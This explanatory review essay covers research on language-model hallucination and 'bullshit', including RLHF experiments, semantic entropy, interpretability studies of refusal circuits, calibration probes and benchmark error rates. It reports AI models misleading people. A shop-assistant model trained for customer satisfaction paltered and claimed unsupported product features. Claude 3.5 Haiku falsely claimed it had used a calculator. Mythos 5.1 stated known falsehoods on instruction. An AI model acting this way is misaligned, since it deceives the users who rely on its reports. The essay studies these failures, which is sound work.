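Liang and colleagues tested two small Llama models in a simulated shop where a customer asked for a product with a certain feature. The researchers either told the assistant that the cheapest option had the feature, told it that the option lacked the feature, or gave it no information either way. They created 3,600 such scenarios and compared each model with a version trained by human feedback to maximise the customer's immediate satisfaction. The table gives the share of scenarios in which Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature.

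| Information given to the assistant | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The older Llama-2-7b changed in much the same way, and its Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that training mainly weakened the model's commitment to reporting the facts, rather than its grasp of them. In one example, a customer wanted a television with an OLED screen. Before training, the assistant replied that the screen type of two sets was not specified. After training, it suggested that those sets might offer "deeper blacks" and "more vibrant colors".

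Customers gave the new assistant the top satisfaction rating for more than 80% of its replies. But it also paltered more, meaning it more often misled people with statements that are literally true. A test for false statements alone would miss this. After training, paltering was the tactic most strongly associated with bad purchases, ahead of unsupported claims.

The results on product features are good evidence that a reward for pleasing people can weaken the link between what a model is told and what it claims, but they don't show that human feedback always does this. After training on human feedback, OpenAI's InstructGPT added less unsupported information, and GPT-4 became more truthful on questions about popular myths. The effect depends on what the raters reward, and shoppers who haven't yet received a product can't reward accurate claims about it.

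Other parts of the study are weaker. Liang and colleagues used another language model to detect four kinds of bullshit, including paltering and empty rhetoric, and checked its judgements against human raters' judgements. The model often agreed with the majority, but the raters hardly agreed with one another, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

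The paper also reports index values of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, which would make both almost completely indifferent to truth. However, applying the paper's formula to the correlations it reports, −0.48 and −0.13, gives 0.52 and 0.87, so at least one set of numbers must be wrong. The test also used only scenarios in which the assistant had unfavourable information to disclose. If a model's beliefs hardly vary across such scenarios, the correlation may be low even when the model is not indifferent.

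The shop experiment also poses a problem for the view of Hicks and his co-authors. The assistant's claims matched its information fairly well before the extra training and much less well afterwards. If text prediction alone made models completely indifferent to truth, the match would have been poor before the extra training too.

### Whether bullshit needs a speaker

Several critics reply that a chatbot can't be a bullshitter because it isn't a speaker. Wind in the trees may make a "shhh" sound, but it isn't telling anyone to be quiet. Fisher (2024), a philosopher at Cardiff University, uses this example to show that the difficulty goes beyond step 3 of the argument. If a model has no mental states, it may be unable to say anything, in which case it can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says. Springer Nature Communities' *When the Wrong AI Gets Called "Bullshit"* presents an article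 that similarly calls the charge a category error, because Frankfurt's concept assumes a speaker capable of knowledge. Springer Nature Communities' *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* says the danger is instead systems that simulate expertise without logical grounding.

This is a good objection to calling ChatGPT a bullshitter in Frankfurt's full sense, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to trust an answer. One could drop the word and still worry that a system produces statements without regard to the evidence. Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Bullshit in the Language Games played by ChatGPT*, instead use statistical analysis to study the text itself. They propose that chatbots play a "language game of bullshit", in the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's sense of a pattern of language use with its own rules.

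Fisher defines "mindless bullshitting", which doesn't require a mind, as responding to a request for facts with a statement without assessing whether it is true. A model that only generates the next word does this by default, but one that first checks its answer, or passes on information it has retrieved, does not. A made-up story doesn't count either, because the user didn't ask for facts.

Fisher illustrates the change with a question she asked ChatGPT about the time John Major, a former British prime minister, fell into a pond. She knew of no such incident. In October 2023 ChatGPT described how he had fallen in at a local event in the summer of 1992 and emerged smiling. A month later it replied that there was no documented incident. Fisher doesn't know what caused the change, and notes that other users could still get false accounts from similar questions.

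Under her definition the fault can be fixed, but the standard is low. She accepts that a model can avoid bullshitting even if its sources are bad and its answer is false, just as a person who sincerely repeats a mistake is not bullshitting. A chatbot that checked every claim against an unreliable gossip site would meet this standard, while one that answered accurately from its parameters might not, even though users would have good reason to prefer the second.

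### Whether training for accuracy amounts to caring about truth

Step 2 of the argument describes pretraining better than a finished chatbot, because developers can also reward a model for correct answers and penalise it for false ones, as in the TruthRL experiment. Wachter and colleagues similarly argue against the bullshit charge, saying that a system that operates under constraints designed to promote truth is not wholly unconcerned with it, even if the concern comes from the developers.

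The argument for hard bullshit strengthens this reply. Hicks and his co-authors suggest that a selection process can give ChatGPT a purpose, which may count as an intention. If selecting for convincing answers gives a model the purpose of being convincing, selecting for correct answers should give it the purpose of being correct. They would need to explain why only selection for convincing answers counts.

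They could answer that training rewards whatever the grader accepts, which may differ from the truth. This is a serious problem when people grade answers they can't check, as the shop experiment shows. It is less serious when software compares a model's answer with a known correct one, though the model may still learn habits that work only on questions of that type. Wachter and colleagues, who are also sceptical, call language models "incidental truth tellers" and think human feedback tends to favour persuasive answers and facts that are easy to verify.

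More recent criticism also addresses whether the word "bullshit" is useful. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that earlier replies, including those by Fisher and by the philosophers David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan, answer the bullshit argument only partly or not on its own terms. He finds the argument incoherent in its broader aims and offers a different account of what language models are for. He also thinks the word is harmful in education because it undermines efforts to teach students to use chatbots safely. Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit* describes teachers who bring chatbots into their courses and train students to question the output. A student who has learned that all of it is bullshit has little reason to practise telling good answers from bad ones. But a blunt word may prompt some students to check answers they would otherwise accept.

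### A true answer with a real source

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what year a state court decided an obscure property dispute. The chatbot searches the web, finds the ruling, answers "1931" and links to the ruling, which gives that date. The answer contains no hallucination or confabulation. Fisher wouldn't count it as mindless bullshitting, because the chatbot passed on what it had retrieved, and Wachter and colleagues would have no obvious reason to call it careless.

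Hicks and his co-authors would still call a chatbot's answers bullshit when it can search a database. In their view, the chatbot generates both its search query and its answer as likely-looking text, and it uses the database to make the answer more convincing, not to convey what the database contains.

One way to test whether the chatbot's answer depends on the ruling is to change the date in a copy of the ruling to 1932. If the chatbot then answers "1932", its answer depends on the source, as a careful clerk's would. The chatbot may still have no attitude towards truth, but that alone gives the user no reason to distrust the date.

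Removing the document is a harder test. If the chatbot then gave some other year with equal confidence, the charge of indifference would mean in practice that the system answers whether or not it has evidence. Demir's test of legal citations was similar, and the models often chose another ruling when the correct one was missing from the list. A single correct answer can't reveal this fault, since a system that guesses when it lacks evidence and one that abstains could both have answered "1931" with the document in front of them.

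## Whether a model can tell what it does not know

A chatbot can abstain at the right moments only if its internal calculations differ between facts it has learned and facts it lacks. If they do, rewards for abstaining can teach it to use that difference, and "indifferent to truth" is too strong a description. Otherwise, some confident errors will remain whatever developers reward. Researchers have found a difference by several methods, but they disagree about how clearly it separates right answers from wrong ones and whether it still does so on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

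### Models that rate their own answers

The best-known early evidence comes from Anthropic. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model answer a question, then showed it the answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They took the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. Answers with a confidence above 50% were substantially more accurate than answers overall, and the gain grew with the size of the model. The method worked better if the model also saw several of its other attempts at the same question.

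Researchers trained models to predict whether they could answer a question before proposing an answer. To set the training target for each trivia question, the researchers had the model answer it 30 times and used the share of right answers. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, a model with 52 billion parameters predicted an 18% chance that it knew the answer. The prediction rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question, although the model's training for this task had included no such articles.

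The predictions were less reliable on other tasks. The table shows their AUROC, which measures how well the predictions separated questions the model could usually answer from those it could not. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
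| Writing short programs | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

A model could also do well on this test by learning which questions are hard for everyone, without any information about its own gaps. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of them could answer. Model A's confidence averaged 46% on the questions that only it could answer and 41% on those that only model B could. Model B's averaged 48% on its own questions and 41% on model A's. Each model's confidence therefore reflected some information about its own knowledge, but not much.

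More recent models may be even less able to tell what they do not know, at least in the confidence they state. Moran (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 leading models whether they could answer questions from six tests, and checked whether models that differed in confidence also differed in performance. On factual questions, the models mostly ranked difficulty the same way. The link between confidence and performance collapsed once Moran removed the questions on which all the models agreed. Mathematics seemed to be an exception only because reasoning models solved the problems before rating their confidence.

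A shared sense of difficulty can still warn a user that a question is obscure, but not that one particular model has missed a fact that similar models have learned. Moran's result also does not show whether models have a better signal that they fail to put into words.

### Asking the same question ten times

If a model's answers to the same question vary, that can be one sign that it does not know the answer. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday. Each sounded certain, but the differences between them showed that the model was guessing.

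Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measurement. The difficulty is that a model can word the same answer in many ways, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" should not count as a disagreement. The simplest version of their method works like this:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times. The random draw of tokens lets the answers vary.
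2. Group the answers by meaning. A second language model checks each pair, and two answers belong together if each implies the other.
3. Work out the share of answers, *p*, in each group.
4. Calculate the semantic entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, by adding up *p* ln *p* over all the groups and reversing the sign.
5. If the result is above a chosen threshold, abstain, warn the user or search for a source.

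In one published example, a model asked which protein variant the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes gives the right answer, G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D. If seven out of ten answers were G12C and three were G12D, the semantic entropy would be 0.61. It would range from 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning to 2.30 if each had a different meaning.

The researchers tested the method on five sets of questions with six models, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters. Its AUROC averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that measured variation in wording rather than meaning. Asking the model whether its answer was true, roughly as Kadavath and colleagues had done, scored 0.70. The method also works on longer texts. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who have little written about them online, and software split these into claims, turned each claim into questions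 and asked GPT-4 for fresh answers. Disagreement among those answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that models are better at "knowing what they don't know" than earlier work had suggested. A model's probabilities contain information about what it does not know, but a single answer does not show it.

The method sometimes raises false alarms. Asked when a television service launched, a model answered "1998" on some attempts and "1 October 1998" on others, and the software treated these as different answers. More seriously, the method finds only errors that vary between attempts. Farquhar and colleagues call these errors "confabulations", a narrower use of the word than Edwards's. A model that has learned a popular myth may repeat it on every attempt, which gives a semantic entropy of zero.

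### How a familiar name switches off caution

Researchers have also looked inside models for the step at which a model declines to answer. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) describes doing this with sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into many patterns. Some patterns were active when the model recognised an athlete or a film, and others when it did not. By strengthening one kind or the other, the researchers could make the model refuse questions about well-known people or invent details about unknown ones. The researchers found these patterns in a model that had only been pretrained, but the patterns also affected refusals in the chatbot built from it. This suggests that post-training uses a signal that is already there.

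In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced more of this mechanism in one of the company's smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used the name Michael Batkin, which the model did not recognise. When it merely had to continue a sentence about which sport Batkin plays, it wrote "pickleball". When a user asked the same question in a chat, it apologised that it had no record of him. The researchers' account of the difference has four steps:

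1. Any question in a chat activates a group of "can't answer" patterns, so declining is the default.
2. An unfamiliar name strengthens these patterns.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" patterns, which suppress the "can't answer" patterns.
4. With the default switched off, the model gives its most probable answer, "basketball".

The researchers tested this account by changing the activity directly. When they activated the "known entity" patterns during the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those patterns during the question about Jordan, it sometimes answered as if unsure.

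The mechanism fails when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name had activated some of the "known entity" patterns, though more weakly than Jordan's. When the researchers suppressed these patterns strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without this intervention, when they asked about a less famous researcher. Users therefore have reason to be especially careful with obscure questions about famous people, because a familiar name may stop the model from declining even when it lacks the answer.

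This evidence comes from a few prompts and one model. The researchers had to make large changes to get clear effects, and strengthening the "unfamiliar name" patterns was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. They think they found only part of the mechanism.

The same study gives some reason to doubt the claim by Hicks and his co-authors that a chatbot produces every answer in the same way. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, the researchers could trace how it calculated the answer. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the researchers found no sign of any calculation. They called the second case bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense. Their method can miss some of the model's activity, but the difference between the two cases suggests that "bullshit" describes some of a model's answers much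 better than others.

### Signals that fail on new questions

A developer could use these internal differences by training a probe, a small program that predicts from a model's internal activity whether its answer is true. A probe trained on one set of questions often fails on others, which would not happen if models had a single marker for truth. The probe that Farquhar and colleagues used for comparison got worse when its training questions came from a different set than its test questions. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reports a similar result for a more elaborate design. After training on two sets of questions, neither the new design nor a standard probe worked reliably on a third.

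In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth also worked on the other four, but they did poorly when a model lied to please a user or when the prompt told it to play a dishonest person. Users expect false statements from a model in the dishonest role, so a probe that works only in ordinary conversation may be detecting whether a statement fits expectations.

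In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) offer an explanation of why such signals fail. They trained ten models, each small enough to run on one processor, to predict the probability they would give to the right option in a multiple-choice question. Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on questions about topics left out of the training.

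The improvement came from two different signals. When one model was trained and tested on similar topics in arithmetic, its predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy. In medicine, where the test topics differed more from the training topics, its predictions followed its accuracy less closely (0.81) than its consistency (0.94), which is how heavily the model favours one option, whether or not that option is right. So the signal that carried over to new subjects was much the same as what semantic entropy measures.

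If a model gives 95% of its probability to a wrong option, its chance of being right is at most 5%, but a prediction of its accuracy based on consistency will be high. On the medical questions, the model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the chance level with four options, although its actual accuracy on many of them was lower. This may help explain why the confidence training by Damani and colleagues only partly improved calibration on unfamiliar tests.

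Discrimination can also vary by subject within one model. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) covers 33 leading models and 1,500 exam-style questions. One model had an AUROC of 0.71 overall, with 0.89 on applied and professional subjects but 0.49 on natural science, which is no better than chance. A developer who set a threshold from the overall figure would filter that model's natural science answers more or less at random.

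### Confessions

The confession training described earlier (Joglekar and colleagues, 2025) did not carry over to hallucinations. One might expect such training to work if the model had usable information about its own errors. Yona and colleagues infer that a developer cannot train a model to report errors that it does not represent internally.

That explanation is reasonable for errors a model makes every time, but less convincing for errors that change from one attempt to the next. Farquhar and colleagues showed that these changing errors show up in the model's probabilities, and a model that reviews a single written answer may not have access to that information. The experiment is good evidence that training a model to be candid is not enough, but weaker evidence that the model contains no sign of its errors.

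### What it costs to withhold the errors

Yona, a researcher at Google, and her co-authors make the most developed argument from this evidence. They claim that models have become more accurate on factual questions mostly by storing more facts, and have improved much less at recognising where their knowledge ends. They suspect that perfect recognition may be impossible, in which case a developer who wants very few false answers must also make the model withhold many true ones.

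They illustrate the drawback with a simulation of 25,000 answers, 75% of them right. Each answer received a randomly drawn confidence score. Scores tended to be high for right answers and low for wrong ones, but the two distributions overlapped heavily. They then adjusted the scores so that calibration was almost perfect. The AUROC was 0.71. They raised the confidence threshold for answering until the model gave wrong answers to only 5% of all questions.

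At that point, the model had discarded 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would discard about 28%. Per 100 questions, this works out as follows:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering everything | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| AUROC of 0.71 | 36 | 5 | 59 |
| AUROC of 0.85 | 54 | 5 | 41 |

Even after this loss of right answers, about one in eight of the answers given in the middle row is wrong. The loss falls below 5% only when the AUROC reaches about 0.95. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, AUROC values for realistic factual questions were mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

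Those studies mainly used older models. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports discrimination of 0.92 for GPT-5, well above that range. But it was a pilot with 108 multiple-choice trials per model, and discrimination did not rise steadily with capability. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.79, while the smaller GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.87.

The AUROC alone also doesn't determine how many right answers a model must give up to avoid wrong ones. The second invented model in the discussion of confidence above had an AUROC of 0.81, lower than 0.85, yet it could cut its wrong answers from 40 to 5 by giving up only a quarter of its right ones, because its errors were concentrated among its low-confidence answers. Yona and colleagues recognise this, and recommend that researchers publish the whole curve of right answers against wrong ones. Their figure of 52% is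 best read as an example of how many right answers can be lost when the signal is weak.

### Hedging instead of abstaining

The proposed solution is faithful uncertainty, which means hedging each answer to match the model's uncertainty about it. Suppose a well-calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers. If it abstains on all of them, the user loses 60 right answers. If it states them all as fact, the user gets 40 confident errors. If it hedges, the user gets the 60 right answers along with a warning that any of the 100 may be wrong.

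They measure the match in three steps:

1. Confidence is the share of repeated answers that do not contradict the claim.
2. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give to the claim, judging only by its wording.
3. Faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between the two, taken over all the claims in the response.

If four out of ten repeated answers contradict a date, the model's confidence in it is 0.6. A flat statement of the date might have a decisiveness of 0.95, which gives a faithfulness of 0.65. "I think it was 3 July, but I'm not sure" might have a decisiveness of 0.6, which gives a perfect faithfulness of 1. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on a version of this measure that weights all confidence levels equally. A model whose wording had no relation to its confidence would score 0.5.

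Yona and colleagues think this goal is easier to reach than eliminating errors, because the model's wording has to match only its own probabilities, not the outside world. They also argue that a model with web search needs the same ability to decide when to search and how far to trust a document that conflicts with what it has learned. A chatbot that searches for everything may make few errors, but it runs unnecessary searches and has no other safeguard when a search fails.

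Training a model to say when it does not know something is hard. The model's knowledge changes during training, so a fixed set of example answers soon goes out of date. If an example says "I don't know" about a fact the model has since learned, it trains the model to express false doubt. The model might also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions someone obscure. This would repeat the weakness Anthropic found, where the model's caution depended on the name rather than the fact.

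### What the new definition leaves out

Yona and colleagues pair faithful uncertainty with a narrower definition of hallucination as a confident error. One objection is that this definition leaves out part of the problem. In the example of 100 answers, hedging would reduce hallucinations from 40 to 0 without correcting any of the errors. Someone who needs the date of a court ruling would still not have a reliable date.

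Part of this objection is weaker than it looks. A hallucination in the usual sense is also something presented as fact, and an honest hedge changes what a reader can reasonably conclude. A developer also couldn't satisfy the definition by hedging everything, because the hedges have to follow the model's confidence in each answer. But a developer who published only the number of confident errors could report great progress even if the model's answers were no more accurate than before. Developers should also publish the share of answers that are wrong, hedged or not.

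The remaining errors, which a model makes consistently, are also the hardest to catch. The model's confident tone matches its internal state, so faithful uncertainty would warn readers about its guesses but not about what it has learned wrongly. Yona and colleagues accept that only better knowledge can correct such "honest mistakes". Semantic entropy also fails to detect these errors, as does trained confidence on unfamiliar subjects.

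Some researchers reply that models encode whether a statement is true, and that better probes will eventually extract this information. Yona and colleagues consider the search worthwhile but doubt that one marker of truth covers every rare fact. Probes have failed on new data, which supports their doubt but doesn't rule out a better probe.

### Models that withhold errors more selectively

In May 2026, Yona and colleagues published a plot of leading models' results on a version of SimpleQA. Most models answered nearly every question and made many errors, while the cautious ones declined many questions they could have answered correctly. No model came close to combining high accuracy with few errors, though Google's later models have made this shortfall look less likely to last.

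Artificial Analysis recorded 56% right and 40% wrong answers for Gemini 3 Pro on the original version of AA-Omniscience. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's newer model got 50% right on that test, with a net score of 42, so only about 8% of its answers were wrong. Wrong answers fell by 80%, as in the simulation, but right answers fell by 11% instead of 28% or 52%. If the newer model also knows more, this comparison overstates how well it can tell what it does not know, because newly learned facts would make up for some of the right answers it withheld.

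A cleaner test uses one model throughout. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues had models abstain if two answers disagreed, a crude form of semantic entropy. This removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, along with about 14% of their right ones. With the simulated signal of 0.71, the same reduction would have removed more than a third of the right answers. Grok 4 lost 27% of its right answers for a similar reduction. Some leading models therefore had a more useful signal than the simulation's main example, but it was far from perfect.

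Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) describes a model that comes even closer to the empty region. On the harder current edition of AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right and only 4% to 5% wrong. This counts against the view that a model must sacrifice a great deal of accuracy to make few errors. It does not refute the claim that perfect separation is impossible, because Carbon did not fully answer more than a third of the questions, and its score doesn't show how many of those it could have answered correctly.

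Claude Fable 5.2 fits the claim about stored facts better. Artificial Analysis lists it at 79% right with a net score of 67, which implies that it answered about 12% of questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it failed to get right. Fable gives few false answers mainly because it has stored so many facts. Carbon has stored fewer but is much better at declining to answer when it lacks the relevant fact.

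## How far error rates have fallen and how the forecasts came out

Error rates have fallen a long way since 2023, but much further on some tasks than others. The newest models rarely invent a reference, and with web search they answer nearly all short factual questions correctly. In longer conversations on specialist subjects, the best systems tested in early 2026 still got about 30% of their claims wrong or cited sources that didn't support them. The forecasts of 2023 and 2024 didn't specify a task, so whether they came true depends partly on which results are used.

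### Facts recalled from memory

Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the latest entries in a series of results on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 hard questions that Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025. At launch, Jackson and colleagues found only three models that gave more right answers than wrong ones. The best, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score of about 5. Gemini 3 Pro soon reached 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. It got 14 percentage points more of the questions right than any earlier model, but it was no better at declining to answer when it didn't know.

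| Model | Date | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 48% | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 53% | 40% | 88% | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026, harder version | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |

The wrong-answer figures can be calculated from the others, within rounding. The last row comes from version 1.1 of the test, released in October 2026, for which Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, so the rise from 43 to 67 probably understates the improvement.

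Fable 5.2 has a hallucination rate of 57%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to about 12 of every 21 questions it failed to get right. When it doesn't have the answer, it still gives a false one more often than not. Claude 4.1 Opus had a lower hallucination rate a year earlier, but it gave false answers to 31% of all the questions, so its users would have seen far more false answers.

Gemini 4 Carbon, on its medium reasoning setting, has the lowest hallucination rate on the current version, at 4%. The results mentioned earlier, 58% right and 4% to 5% wrong, imply a rate of 10% to 12%, so they probably come from a different setting. At either rate, Carbon is far more cautious than Gemini 3 Pro, which got about 40% of an easier set of questions wrong. A low rate alone is not impressive, though. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that probably gets few answers right and declines most of the questions,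 has one of the next-lowest rates, at 8%.

Scores can also rise because a test's questions have leaked into the training text. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps the rest private, which makes it possible to check for this by comparing scores on the two sets. Across 86 models in October 2026, the average net score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, so publishing the questions had evidently not helped the models.

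Other tests of recall show similar caution in some recent models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, includes a test in 12 languages with questions drawn from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. The model got 12.1% of the questions wrong and replied "unsure" to 55.2%. It rejected false premises in questions 80% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

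### When newer models made more errors

Error rates have not fallen steadily. In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. On one of OpenAI's own tests, o3 hallucinated 33% of the time, twice as often as its predecessor o1, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more*. It made more claims than o1, so it made more true ones as well as more false ones. OpenAI wrote that "more research is needed" to understand why. Rewards that give no credit for abstaining are a plausible cause, since the small models in the later TruthRL experiment stopped abstaining when trained with such rewards. But the published results don't show how OpenAI rewarded o3.

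The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 2026. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Opus 5's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience rose to 50% because it answered more often when unsure. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 got slightly more questions right than Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%), but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%, and the two changes cancelled out in the net score. Anthropic similarly reported that Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5, gave more right and more wrong answers, and had a slightly lower net score.

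These reversals fit the argument that errors depend partly on incentives. Mythos 5.1 also more often followed instructions to say things it knew were false, if it judged them fairly harmless. That is closer to lying than to hallucination, and more knowledge would not prevent it.

### Short questions with web search

Models with web search now get nearly perfect scores on some older tests. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5, with reasoning and web search, got 95.1% of SimpleQA right. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers may be wrong, so the test can measure little further improvement. On LongFact, which asks for longer answers about well-documented topics, GPT-5 models got about 1% of claims wrong even without search.

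Google's FACTS benchmark was harder for models of that generation. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, these were the scores on its four parts:

| Model | From memory | With search | Keeping to a supplied text | Describing images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% | 44.1% |
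| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% | 39.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro averaged 68.8% over the four parts. The missing points can include incomplete answers and abstentions as well as false answers, so Hacks/Hackers is too harsh in saying that the model got facts wrong about a third of the time. The parts also use different questions, so the gap between the first two columns may partly reflect the questions rather than the benefit of search. Still, the model that did worst from memory came within about 11 points of the best once it could search. The low scores for images show that progress with text may not carry over to other kinds of input.

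### Long conversations on specialist subjects

Fan and colleagues, at the Swiss university EPFL and research institutes in Tübingen, designed HalluHard because many tests had become too easy. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from the Stanford test of legal research tools. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The model being tested must cite a source for every factual claim, except on the programming questions.

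The scoring works as follows:

1. A program splits the answers into separate claims, each with the source cited for it.
2. It searches the web for the source and reads the full text, including PDFs.
3. It checks whether the source exists and matches the citation.
4. It checks whether the source supports the claim.
5. A claim that fails either check counts as hallucinated, and the result is the share of checkable claims that do.

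In one example, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. A judge who only checked that the paper existed would have missed the error. In programming, the judge marks each response as a whole and looks for invented software packages, functions and options.

Claude Opus 4.5 did best, hallucinating about 30% of its claims with web search and about 60% without it. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives 38.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with search. Errors became more common in later turns, as the models built on their earlier mistakes. Letting a model reason before answering reduced hallucinations, but more reasoning did not always reduce them further.

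Search halved the best model's errors on HalluHard. Most of the remaining errors were subtler ones, in which the model cited a real source that didn't support its claim. The results therefore support both the accounts that stress that search helped and those that stress that it failed. Lawyers who used Lexis+ AI and Westlaw in 2024 also encountered real sources that didn't support the claims they were cited for.

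Fan and colleagues deliberately chose niche topics and counted a true statement with the wrong citation as an error, so their figures of 30% and 60% don't estimate how often a chatbot misleads people. The test also requires a model without search to recall its citations from memory, which few users would ask of it. The judge is imperfect too. On about 120 claims that two people had also checked, it agreed with them 87.9% of the time about whether a source supported a claim, while the two people agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The models date from late 2025, and the gains on AA-Omniscience since then suggest that newer ones would do better.

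Models of roughly the same generation got about 1% of claims wrong on LongFact, which covers well-documented topics, and at least thirty times that rate on HalluHard. The difference in scoring accounts for some of the gap, but one would also expect a gap if errors concentrate on facts that few documents mention.

### Factual errors in everyday conversations

The public depends mostly on the companies' own figures for error rates in everyday use, and OpenAI has published the most. Each row of the table compares two models on the same test, but the tests differ between rows, so the rows can't be compared with each other.

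| OpenAI models | What OpenAI counted | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Incorrect claims | 12.9% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking | Incorrect claims | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking | Responses with a major error | 8.8% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | "Hallucination rate" | 12.2% | 4.2% |

The first row comes from CCStartup's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025), and the GPT-5.2 figures come from Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations*. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on thousands of prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations, and another model checked the answers against the web. The 0.8% error rate is per claim and the 5.8% rate is per response, for the same set of answers. If errors were independent, a response with seven or eight claims would have about a 6% chance of containing an error. At 5.8%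 per response, someone who asks ten questions a day has about a 45% chance of getting at least one major error that day.

GPT-5.1 had been slightly worse than GPT-5 on both measures, so part of GPT-5.2's improvement reversed that decline. In May 2026 OpenAI announced a larger improvement for GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. According to TechYes, it made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on questions about medicine, law, finance and similar subjects, and 37.3% fewer on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

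Such figures can be unstable, as those for GPT-6 Astra were. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of 3 September. The first copies gave error rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. By early evening the figures were 2% and 9.4%, and a day later they were back at 4.2% and 12.2%. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's in the original figures and about a fifth in the temporary ones. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that OpenAI had given "barely any details" about the test and had not stated the number of questions.

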